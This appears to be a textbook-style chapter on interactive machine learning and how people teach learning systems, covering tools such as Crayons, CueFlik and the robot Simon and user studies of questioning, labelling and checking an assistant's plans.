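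Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) describe *INQUIRE* as the first algorithm to use a single measure of information gain across several kinds of interaction, which lets a robot optimise both the kind of question and its content. They note that earlier researchers had concentrated on choosing the best question within each kind of interaction and had given little attention to choosing the kind. *INQUIRE* performed robustly across tasks compared with leading earlier methods. Its designers can also set a cost for each kind of interaction to suit the setting, which steers the robot towards those with lower costs. A factory with a skilled operator might set a low cost for demonstrations, while a care home might set a high one and rely on questions that residents can answer from a chair.

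## Tools that let the user lead the teaching

*INQUIRE* and similar methods let the learner choose what to ask, whereas in interactive machine learning the user usually decides what to teach next. The user gives the system a little information, sees how its behaviour changes and responds. This lets people correct mistakes that the learner's questions would not have covered.

### Short cycles that the user steers

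In *Interactive machine learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen proposed the approach as a loop in which a user trains a classifier, views its output and corrects it. Amershi and colleagues define it by its model updates, which are rapid (the model responds to each input immediately), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (each change is small). Such updates let people with no training in machine learning steer the model by trial and error.

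Amershi and colleagues contrast this with a project to group proteins by structure. Machine learning specialists produced a grouping and showed it to biochemists, who objected that two proteins didn't belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the program and arranged another meeting, a process they found so slow that they developed algorithms for exploring many groupings in one sitting.

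*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) distinguishes interactive machine learning from active learning mainly by who picks the examples. An interactive tool may suggest some, but the user controls the selection. The review acknowledges that a developer could train the same final model by submitting all of the user's inputs as one batch. But the user often couldn't have supplied that batch in advance, because seeing the model's output prompts many of the inputs.

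Amershi and colleagues count film and music recommenders as familiar examples of interactive machine learning. Knox uses a stricter definition in *Interactive Machine Learning*, the slides for a university course, and requires that the person intend to teach. That would exclude someone who watches a film without thinking about what the recommender will infer.

### Painting over the mistakes

Fails and Olsen built a tool called Crayons for designers of interfaces controlled through a camera. Such a designer might need a program that finds a hand in an image, but know nothing about image processing. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, describe how Crayons works:

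1. The designer creates a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background, and paints a few strokes on a photograph.
2. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels.
3. It colours the whole photograph according to the classifier's predictions, in a see-through layer.
4. The designer paints over the mistakes, and the program returns to step 2.

Fails and Olsen wanted training to take no more than three seconds, even with 200,000 painted pixels and 150 features per pixel. Neural networks were much too slow, so they used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the pixels by whether a feature exceeds a threshold. Finding the best thresholds also took too long, so the program searched only the middle 20% of each feature's values. This made the classifier a poorer learner, but designers could correct it so quickly that they reached a good result sooner.

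Five people with brief training used Crayons on four tasks. They continued until the classifier agreed with the researchers' labels on 98% of pixels.

| What the classifier had to find | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| A robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| A laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

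People who painted a little and checked the result often finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks. Four of the five said they mainly paid attention to what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

Fails and Olsen estimated that programming such a classifier by hand takes days, weeks or months, but nobody in the study programmed one by hand. The 98% target is also easy to reach for small objects. If a laser spot covers 100 of an image's 77,000 pixels, a classifier that labels everything as background is 99.9% accurate. The researchers also measured accuracy on the training images, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle new images.

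Crayons did not show users which pixels to paint or when to stop. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a Brigham Young University thesis, tested seven active learning methods for providing this guidance. Three methods designed for Crayons performed about as well as the others and needed much less computation.

### Hearing the result and changing the goal

The Wekinator is a program for building musical instruments that respond to gestures. A musician makes a few gestures and specifies the sound that should go with each. The program learns to produce sounds for these gestures and for others that fall between them, and the musician tests it by playing.

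In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students doing a course assignment, and a professional cellist. The cellist used a bow fitted with sensors, and she trained classifiers to recognise aspects of her bowing, such as speed and direction.

Users could check a model by trying it out or by running cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. The composers never used cross-validation. For each task, the students tried out their models an average of 4.8 times and ran cross-validation once.

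The cellist's experience shows why a good score wasn't enough. She rated every version of each classifier from 1 to 10, and the researchers later compared her ratings with the cross-validation scores for six tasks. Higher scores went with higher ratings in two tasks, but with lower ratings in the other four. In one of those four, she had mislabelled every example of one class, so the examples were easy to learn but the resulting model was useless. In the other three, she had probably varied something else along with the movement she was teaching, such as which string she played, and the model had learned that instead.

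Cross-validation can't detect a mistake that is in all the examples, because it tests the model on those same examples. The cellist noticed the problems when she played, corrected her examples and eventually rated all four models 10. The faults she found were real, but the exact size of the correlations means little because they come from one person and sometimes only a few versions of a model.

The users changed too. Ten students said they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a sensor all the way instead of halfway. The cellist found that a model was confusing two of her bow strokes because she wasn't playing them distinctly enough, and she improved her technique. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model couldn't learn what they had planned or because it did something unexpected that they liked.

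Active learning theory assumes that the target is fixed. A binary search fails if the threshold moves after the first few questions, whereas a user who can see the results can add or delete examples to suit a new goal. But when the goal can change, the user's satisfaction is harder to interpret. The students gave an average score of 4.6 out of 5 to the statement that they could create models that learned what they wanted. That average could include students who found something better than their original plan as well as students who settled for what the model could do.

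### Best matches, worst matches and undo

CueFlik lets people sort the results of an image search by a concept of their own, such as "scenic". The user picks images that fit and images that don't. The program learns which measures of similarity in colour, shape, texture and other properties best separate the two sets, and uses them to rank the other images.

Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment that compared two ways to display the ranking. When people saw only the best and worst matches, they judged the model's quality faster and trained significantly better models than when they saw every image. This seems to conflict with uncertainty sampling, which selects borderline cases because their labels should be the most informative. Dudley and Kristensson explain that the program can't distinguish between a user-added image that is central to the concept and one that is only a minor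 inconsistency. Hiding the borderline images encourages people to use clear examples. In the same experiment, adding images selected by active learning didn't significantly change the quality of the results.

*Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* describes four later displays that give people an overview of the images to guide their choice of training examples. People chose better examples with these displays than with the earlier one, and not knowing when to stop did less harm.

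Amershi and colleagues also added a history of earlier models and an undo function, which makes it safe to try an example to see what happens. One participant said that working without these features felt "like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". People used them and produced better models in the same amount of time, even though they took more actions.

### Which mistakes matter most

A label gives a classifier the right answer but doesn't show how bad each wrong answer would be. For example, losing a genuine email in the spam folder is usually worse than finding spam in the inbox. ManiMatrix, a tool that Kapoor and colleagues built in 2010, lets people express these differences through a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each true class. The user clicks an arrow to request more or fewer cases in one cell, and the program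 highlights every count that changes as a result.

The program then chooses the label ŷ with the lowest expected cost,

Σ P(y | x) C(y, ŷ),

where P(y | x) is the probability that example x belongs to class y, and C(y, ŷ) is the cost of calling it ŷ. Suppose a filter is 90% sure that an email is spam. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, removing the email has an expected cost of 0.1 and keeping it has an expected cost of 0.9, so the filter removes it. If losing a genuine email costs 20, removing it has an expected cost of 2, so the filter keeps it. With these costs, the filter removes an email only when it is more than about 95% sure.

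In a user study that Amershi and colleagues summarise, people new to machine learning could adjust a classifier quickly and effectively in this way. But changing how much weight each kind of mistake gets only trades one kind for another. If the user wants both fewer lost emails and less spam, the filter has to learn more about the emails.

### Asking a classifier why

In a 2011 study described by Amershi and colleagues, Todd Kulesza and colleagues developed a way for people to question a text classifier's decisions and change the reasons behind them. A user could ask why the program had put a message under one topic instead of another, and the program might show a bar graph indicating that it associated the word "job" more with news than with résumés. If the user disagreed, they could drag the bars to change those associations.

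The classifier used naive Bayes, a method that multiplies together the evidence from each word. If "job" is twice as common in messages about news as in résumés, its presence halves a message's odds of being a résumé. If the user reverses the bars, the word doubles those odds instead, making them four times as high as before. An article about unemployment that the program had rated 3 to 1 in favour of news would now be 4 to 3 in favour of résumés.

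Most participants significantly improved their classifiers, but all of them ran into obstacles. They had trouble choosing which of the thousands of words to adjust, and they struggled to understand why changing one word affected messages that seemed unrelated, as with the article about unemployment. A shortlist of words, like those in the feature queries described earlier, might help users choose but wouldn't make the side effects easier to predict.

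In a 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked and how their feedback would affect it. Users could rate songs or steer the recommender towards particular features of the music. They welcomed the explanation, and those who learned more about the recommender as they used it were more satisfied with its choices. But people who liked the music may have been more willing to learn about the recommender, so the study doesn't prove that understanding it made them more satisfied. According to Dudley and Kristensson, a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues found that detailed explanations are useful if people can act on them to get better results.

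Dudley and Kristensson also cite 2014 work by Kulesza and colleagues on how a person's idea of a category can change during labelling. Someone sorting emails might file a colleague's party invitation under "work", then decide after seeing several more invitations that they need their own category. The earlier labels are now wrong, although the person made no mistake when giving them.

Critiquing a film suggestion requires less knowledge of the program. Vig, Sen and Riedl added critiques to the recommendation website MovieLens in 2011. A user could respond to a suggestion with "Like this, but less violent" or "Like this, but more cerebral", and the program used other users' tags to look for similar films that fitted the request. Amershi and colleagues report that 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. These figures don't measure whether the critiques helped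 people find better films.

Large neural networks are harder to edit in this way. Dudley and Kristensson observed in 2018 that such networks gave people no clear way to inspect or interact with them. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's instructions can also see the effect quickly, in its next reply, but the new instructions don't change what the model has learned. A reward model built from named concepts, like the one described earlier that scores helpfulness and readability, could give people something more like Kulesza's bars. They would search through ten concepts instead of thousands of words, though changing one might still affect unrelated replies in ways that surprise them.

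### Six principles for the interface

Dudley and Kristensson drew six design principles from studies of these and other tools. The table pairs each with an example from their review.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Make the task's goals and limits explicit | When CueFlik displayed a graph of the model's reliability, users made raising it their main aim. |
| Help users understand how confident the model is | Some tools show confidence through colour, but this didn't improve people's performance with a speech recogniser. |
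| Capture what users intend, not just what they do | ReGroup, which helps people sort their social media contacts into groups, treats skipping a contact as a sign that the person doesn't belong. |
| Present the data effectively | People can review many images at a glance, but usually have to play recordings one after another. |
| Make the most of interaction | People can draw directly on an image, edit an example or undo a step. |
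| Keep users engaged | People who saw a program's predictions about their restaurant reviews were motivated to correct them. |

The principles can conflict. For example, a reliability graph helps people understand the model but can also distract them from the task. Some of the advice is also untested. Dudley and Kristensson suggest that people who understand the overall task and its limits may choose better corrections, but say this still needs research.

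### When more control makes a worse model

The main objection to these tools is that people can use their extra control to make a model worse. Dudley and Kristensson cite several examples. Some users of an early tool for building decision trees by hand put a lot of effort into raising the accuracy score for little real gain. EnsembleMatrix lets people combine classifiers by adjusting how much each one counts, and the participant with the highest accuracy on the training data had built a model that did poorly on new data. CueFlik's users typically continued after their model had reached its best performance, so they ended with a worse version.

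Chance explains part of this. Suppose someone makes 20 versions of a classifier, each right 80% of the time, and tests them on the same 100 examples. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 87% by luck. Versions of the same model share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a user who keeps adjusting the model and picks the version with the highest score will still tend to overestimate its accuracy. Testing that version on fresh examples would reveal the overestimate.

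Giving users control can still be worthwhile. Amershi and colleagues also report that people using EnsembleMatrix built combinations of classifiers in a one-hour session that matched the best published ones for the same data. In pilot tests, abstrackr, a program that learns from medical reviewers as they screen research papers, cut the reviewers' workload by about 40% by identifying many irrelevant papers. Amershi and colleagues conclude that richer interaction was often, but not always, beneficial in the studies they reviewed, and that designers need to test each new interface with the people who will use it.

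Such tests have to cover the person and the model together, because what is best for one may not suit the other. Dudley and Kristensson describe a system for auditing health insurance claims that showed auditors similar claims one after another, instead of choosing the next claim by the model's confidence. The auditors spent less time switching between kinds of case, and the system's developers estimated that this cut the time per claim by 27%. A test of only how much the model learned from each answer would not have measured this benefit.

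Testing a teaching tool with people is harder than testing an algorithm, because a person who has already taught a concept can't return to the task as a beginner. If the concept is personal, such as which photographs look scenic, that person may also be the only one who can judge the result. Evidence about professional users has also been slow to arrive. Fails and Olsen designed Crayons for interface designers in 2003, but *Addressing UX Practitioners’ Challenges in Designing ML Applications* (2023) noted that there was still no concrete evidence that such tools benefit designers in practice. To investigate, the study gave 27 designers Google's Teachable Machine, a tool for training models without writing code.

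## How people answer, and how being asked changes them

People who train a classifier with Crayons or CueFlik decide when to add an example. A learner that asks questions takes over part of that decision. In studies with people, these questions affected how much control teachers felt they had and how carefully they checked the learner's work. The selection rules described earlier don't account for these effects.

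### A robot that asked after every example

Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people teach the robot Simon concepts such as HOUSE, mainly to test when a robot should ask questions. The person and the robot took turns. The person arranged two paper cutouts on a table, then either labelled the arrangement or tested Simon by asking, for example, whether it was a house. Simon responded and blinked its ear lights to show that it was ready for the next example. Its questions were requests to swap one of the cutouts, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle.

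Each person taught four concepts, one in each of these modes:

| Mode | When Simon asked |
|---|---|
| No questions | Never |
| Constant | After every label |
| Occasional | After a label that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible arrangements could teach it nothing |
| On request | Only when the person asked whether it had any questions |

The researchers stressed that nobody had to do what Simon asked.

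When Simon asked nothing, only 6 of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. In all three questioning modes, Simon learned significantly more accurately and needed fewer labels, with no significant difference between the modes. People found it hard to keep track of what they had covered, even though there were only 552 possible arrangements.

Teachers also misjudged Simon's progress. When Simon asked no questions, they tended to overestimate how much it had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. When it did ask, their estimates were closer but too low, so they often kept teaching after Simon had finished learning. As a result, the sessions with questions weren't significantly shorter.

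Teachers felt significantly less in control when Simon questioned them constantly than in any other mode. Even so, that mode scored 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the person had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), which is close to equal control. One participant found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded, and Amershi and colleagues report that some lost track of what they were teaching. Someone who has stopped thinking can still answer questions about labels, but is less likely to volunteer a good example. This mattered in the study because people could change both cutouts at once, while Simon could ask them to change only one.

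The researchers also made people choose between the occasional and on-request modes. A third preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, because it took less effort and felt more balanced. The rest preferred to decide for themselves. The on-request mode drew the fewest complaints, though some people said it took longer or they forgot to invite questions. Some people felt that the timing of Simon's questions in the occasional mode was random.

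Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone taught without questions first. Each mode also had its own concept, and people found some more intuitive than others. The researchers varied the order of the three questioning modes, so practice is less of a problem when comparing those.

### Why people ignored some of the questions

People answered the largest share of Simon's questions in the constant mode, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share in the two less demanding modes.

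One reason is that Simon's questions were often worse in the other modes. It could ask for only one swap at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful arrangement. Suppose Simon has learned that a house needs a pink triangle above a square, but not whether the sizes matter. If the table holds a yellow circle above a green triangle, Simon might first ask for a pink triangle on top. The bottom piece still isn't a square, so the new arrangement can't be a house, and Simon would learn nothing from the person's label.

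These wasted steps become more common as the robot learns, because fewer arrangements remain worth asking about. In the occasional mode, Simon often did not ask questions until that stage, and most of the questions people declined were uninformative. Some people had first tested Simon on the arrangement and found that it already gave the right answer.

People declined a larger share of the informative questions in the constant mode, as the researchers had originally expected. The overall response rate therefore reflected both people's patience and the quality of the questions.

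Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that the teacher led from the start in the occasional and on-request modes and may not have wanted to give up control later. Even a useful question can interrupt someone who is working through the colours one by one and may not want to switch to sizes.

### Asking again in case the answer was wrong

Guillory and Bilmes (2011), in *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise*, built a website that helped people choose something to watch on Netflix by asking about genre, release year, running time and cast. Each answer narrowed a catalogue of about 11,000 titles, so a single mistaken answer could eliminate the right title.

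The researchers compared three ways of handling mistakes:

1. The first version dropped a title as soon as it conflicted with one answer.
2. The second dropped a title only after two conflicts.
3. The third treated a clear mismatch as two conflicts and a near miss, such as a related genre, as one. It also let one recommendation stand in for similar titles.

The table shows the average ratings from 59 survey responses, where 5 means "strongly agree".

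| Statement | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful for finding things to watch | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Its questions were easy to answer | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Its recommendations matched my answers | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| It asked the right number of questions | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Forty-five of the 59 people rated the simplest version at least as useful as the other two. Several said the second version asked too many questions, and one complained that its questions were too similar to earlier ones. The third version avoided that complaint, but more people objected that it made poor or unexpected recommendations too early.

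Amershi and colleagues cite the film study and the one with Simon as evidence that people don't want to act as oracles, endlessly telling a computer whether it is right. The film study gives only mild support for that. People complained about too many questions in only one of the three versions, and they found the questions easy in all three. The repetition seems to have been what bothered them. They had no way of knowing that the second version needed some repetition to protect them from their own mistakes.

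Several people wanted to be able to answer "Maybe", which would let them mark their unreliable answers and give the system less reason to doubt the others. Guillory and Bilmes note that "Maybe" would cause problems for a method that assumes perfect answers, but theirs could treat it as noise. They blame the disappointing results on the scoring rules they wrote by hand, and suggest learning those rules from data.

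### What to show people along with the question

A learner can also try to prevent mistakes by giving people more information when it asks. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) identified five common elements of the questions earlier systems asked: the amount of context, how detailed or abstract that context was, the learner's predicted answer, its uncertainty, and a request for feedback. They tested these in two studies. In one, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, people sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted. The researchers compared these judgements with the strangers' own reports.

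According to Amershi and colleagues, people in both studies labeled data most accurately when they saw enough context and the learner's prediction, but not the learner's uncertainty. A fitness tracker might therefore get the most accurate labels by showing the time, the place and its prediction that the user was cycling, but not its 60% confidence in that prediction.

Showing a prediction has a risk that average accuracy can hide. Suppose a person working alone labels 80% of examples correctly. With a correct prediction on the screen, they are right 95% of the time, and with a wrong one, 60%. If 70% of the predictions are correct, the person's overall accuracy rises to

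0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

But an active learner tends to ask about the examples it finds hardest. If only half of its predictions on those examples are correct, the person's accuracy falls to 77.5%, lower than if they had seen no prediction. The person also corrects only 60% of the learner's mistakes instead of 80%, and the learner has the most to gain from those corrections.

People may also give answers that are too simple, such as approving without qualification a way of pouring cereal that worked only with a full box. In *How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?*, a social robot learned to recognise poses, and simplistic answers sometimes made its active learning worse. Having the robot trust people's answers less preserved the benefits of active learning in experiments with 24 users, even when the answers were inaccurate. Lowering β has a similar effect in the choice models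 described earlier.

### How long an answer takes

Researchers in active learning usually measure a teacher's effort by the number of labels, but the teacher is more likely to notice the time. In 2008, Settles, Craven and Friedland measured how long people took to label examples. The times varied considerably between examples and between people, and a learner that ignored them might do no better than one that chose examples at random. In some cases, a model could learn to predict the times from a few examples, and it did so more accurately than simple estimates based on a document's length.

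Active learning can make this problem worse, because the examples that confuse a learner are often hard for people too. Suppose a learner needs either 200 random examples, which take 6 seconds each to label, or 100 well-chosen ones, which take 12. Active learning halves the number of labels, but the teacher spends 20 minutes either way.

The same could happen with comparisons if the learner keeps showing people two videos that are almost equally good. Hesitation could be useful evidence here, since someone who takes 20 seconds to choose may find the videos closer than someone who chooses at once, though the slower person may also have been distracted. If people tire during a long session, a β estimated at the start could be too high by the end, and overestimating a teacher's reliability is more damaging than underestimating it.

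How much time people will give depends partly on what they think their answers are for. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Rashid and colleagues on the film website MovieLens. People who saw how valuable their ratings would be to the whole community rated more films than those who didn't, and people who saw the value to users with similar tastes rated even more.

### Clarifying questions and the checks that follow

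An assistant's questions can also change how people treat its work afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) tested this with 180 people, who used a language model assistant to make everyday plans such as choosing an apartment or organising a group dinner. Half received a plan immediately, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

Each plan covered three decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but could either install it themselves or have someone do it. The assistant might ask which they preferred, then recommend a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. That plan would match the user's answer but miss the deadline.

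Everyone received three plans, each for a different scenario. One plan met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement. The requirements stayed on screen, so people could find each fault by checking the plan against them. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs in advance, which kept the plans in the two groups similar in length and structure. After reading a plan, people either accepted it unchanged or selected the parts they wanted to change and wrote a request.

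| | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Plans for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| All plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
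| Faulty paragraphs that people left alone | 57% | 66% | No |
| Faults that people named in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered questions checked the plans less and accepted more of them. They spent less time even on correct plans, so the time the other group spent dealing with faults doesn't fully explain the difference.

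It is less certain that the questions made people miss more faults. The assistant chose at random wherever it hadn't asked about a preference. For someone with a firm preference on all three decisions, a plan made without questions had a one in eight chance of matching them all, and a plan made after two questions had a one in two chance. Some people who weren't asked questions may therefore have rejected a faulty plan because they disliked another part of it. Detection was lower after questions on all three measures that concern the fault itself (the last three rows of the table), but none of those differences was significant. The researchers note that a smaller effect might be detectable with a larger sample.

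A comparison within the group that answered questions gives more direct evidence. Each person received one plan with a fault in a decision the assistant had asked about and another with a fault in the decision it hadn't asked about.

| | Fault in a decision it asked about | Fault in the other decision | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted unchanged | 60% | 43% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs that people left alone | 72% | 59% | Yes |
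| Faults that people named in a request | 23% | 37% | Yes |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 37% | 43% | No |

People were therefore less likely to report a broken deadline if the assistant had just asked them how they wanted the lock installed.

There are at least two plausible reasons. After the assistant has asked about a decision and used the answer, the user may feel the matter is settled. The researchers relate this to grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. Alternatively, the paragraph on that decision may look right because it contains what the user chose, whereas the paragraph on the other decision had an even chance of containing the option they didn't want. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Familiarity with the options might also have made the plans quicker to read, but that alone wouldn't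 explain why people felt less need to double-check them.

People who were asked questions also felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who weren't asked) and were more satisfied with it. They requested a different option for reasons of taste on 11% of plans, compared with 19% in the other group. Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust could have missed the change in how carefully people checked.

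Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Suppose one plan in ten is faulty and people accept plans at the rates in the experiment. With questions, they would accept faulty plans in 5.2% of all cases instead of 3.9%, and correct plans in 68% instead of 55%. About 7% of the accepted plans would be faulty either way. That would be a good trade-off for a dinner booking, where a fault is a nuisance and rewriting a good plan wastes time. It could be a bad one for a medical or financial decision, where the harm from one accepted fault may outweigh the time saved on many revisions.

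Real users might check more carefully, because these participants didn't have to live with their plans. They might also check less if faults were rarer than in this experiment, where two thirds of the plans contained one. The experiment covered only faults that people could find by rereading the requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted its source.

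### When a robot only seems to learn

Teachers also adjust to what they believe a learner has understood, and they can be wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching sessions by how closely the robot's learning follows the teaching. A robot may learn nothing from a session, update once at the end, update after each task or part of a task, or learn continuously. Some systems combine several of these.

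The teacher usually can't see the robot's updates and has to infer them from its behaviour. Dallas and colleagues therefore classified 20 earlier studies both by when the robot actually learned and by when the teacher would have thought it was learning.

How responsive a robot looked often didn't match how much it learned. In some studies, the robot learned nothing during the session, but its gaze or scripted movements made it look responsive. People still adapted to it, for example by exaggerating their actions or changing their timing, but this had no effect on what the robot would do later.

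A robot that only appears to be learning can also prompt people to teach better. In a study by Hou and colleagues, the robot learned only after people had finished demonstrating, but in one condition it moved to a new position between demonstrations. People in that condition thought variety was more important and gave more varied demonstrations, and the robot performed better. The movement worked like a wordless demonstration query because it prompted people to show the task from a new position.

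In another study, some people gave all their demonstrations before the robot started to learn, while others taught a robot that learned along the way and asked for particular demonstrations. The first group repeated themselves more and reported a higher mental workload. The comparison doesn't show whether learning along the way, asking, or both made the difference.

Dallas and colleagues based their work on 20 existing studies, all from the reference list of a single review. Some of their conclusions rest on only a few studies with different robots and tasks. Their scale is most useful for helping designers check when a robot updates against when its behaviour implies that it has.

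### Designing the questions around the teacher

Most people who taught the robot Simon wanted to control when it asked questions, but some forgot to invite them. A robot could instead show that it has a question, for instance by lighting its ears, and wait until the teacher is ready. It could also let teachers leave the timing of questions to it, since a third of Simon's teachers preferred that. Cakmak and colleagues recommend deciding early who leads, because people who had taken control seemed reluctant to give it up.

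They also recommend avoiding questions whose answers the robot already knows, because these can make people doubt the rest. Simon could have asked for both cutouts at once when it needed to, though each request would then have been harder to follow. A system that repeats a question to guard against mistakes, as the film website did, could explain that it is checking an earlier answer. It could also offer "Maybe" as an answer, so that people don't have to guess.

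Rosenthal and Dey's results support giving people context and the learner's prediction. When the learner asks about its hardest cases, it may be safer to collect the person's answer first, then show the prediction and let them reconsider. This takes longer, so it makes most sense where wrong labels do the most harm.

For assistants that ask clarifying questions, *Is That Clear?* suggests extra automatic checks on the parts of a plan that the questions covered, because people reported the fewest faults there. The assistant could also list which requirements it has checked and which parts of the plan rest on assumptions. Marking a whole topic as "covered" might make people more likely to skip it. For an important decision, the assistant could ask the user to check a particular requirement, such as whether the delivery date meets the deadline. The researchers haven't tested these remedies, and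 each extra check adds back some of the effort that the questions saved.

Developers also need to measure what people do after they answer. In this experiment, satisfaction rose while checking fell, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have considered the questions a complete success. Developers can find out how many faults users accept by planting a few known ones in test plans, as the researchers did.

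Finally, a robot can help its teacher by showing how much it has learned. Simon's teachers often kept teaching after it had learned the concept. Simon could have detected that only one hypothesis remained and told them. Inviting a few test questions at that point would still be wise, because a mistaken label could have left Simon with the wrong hypothesis.
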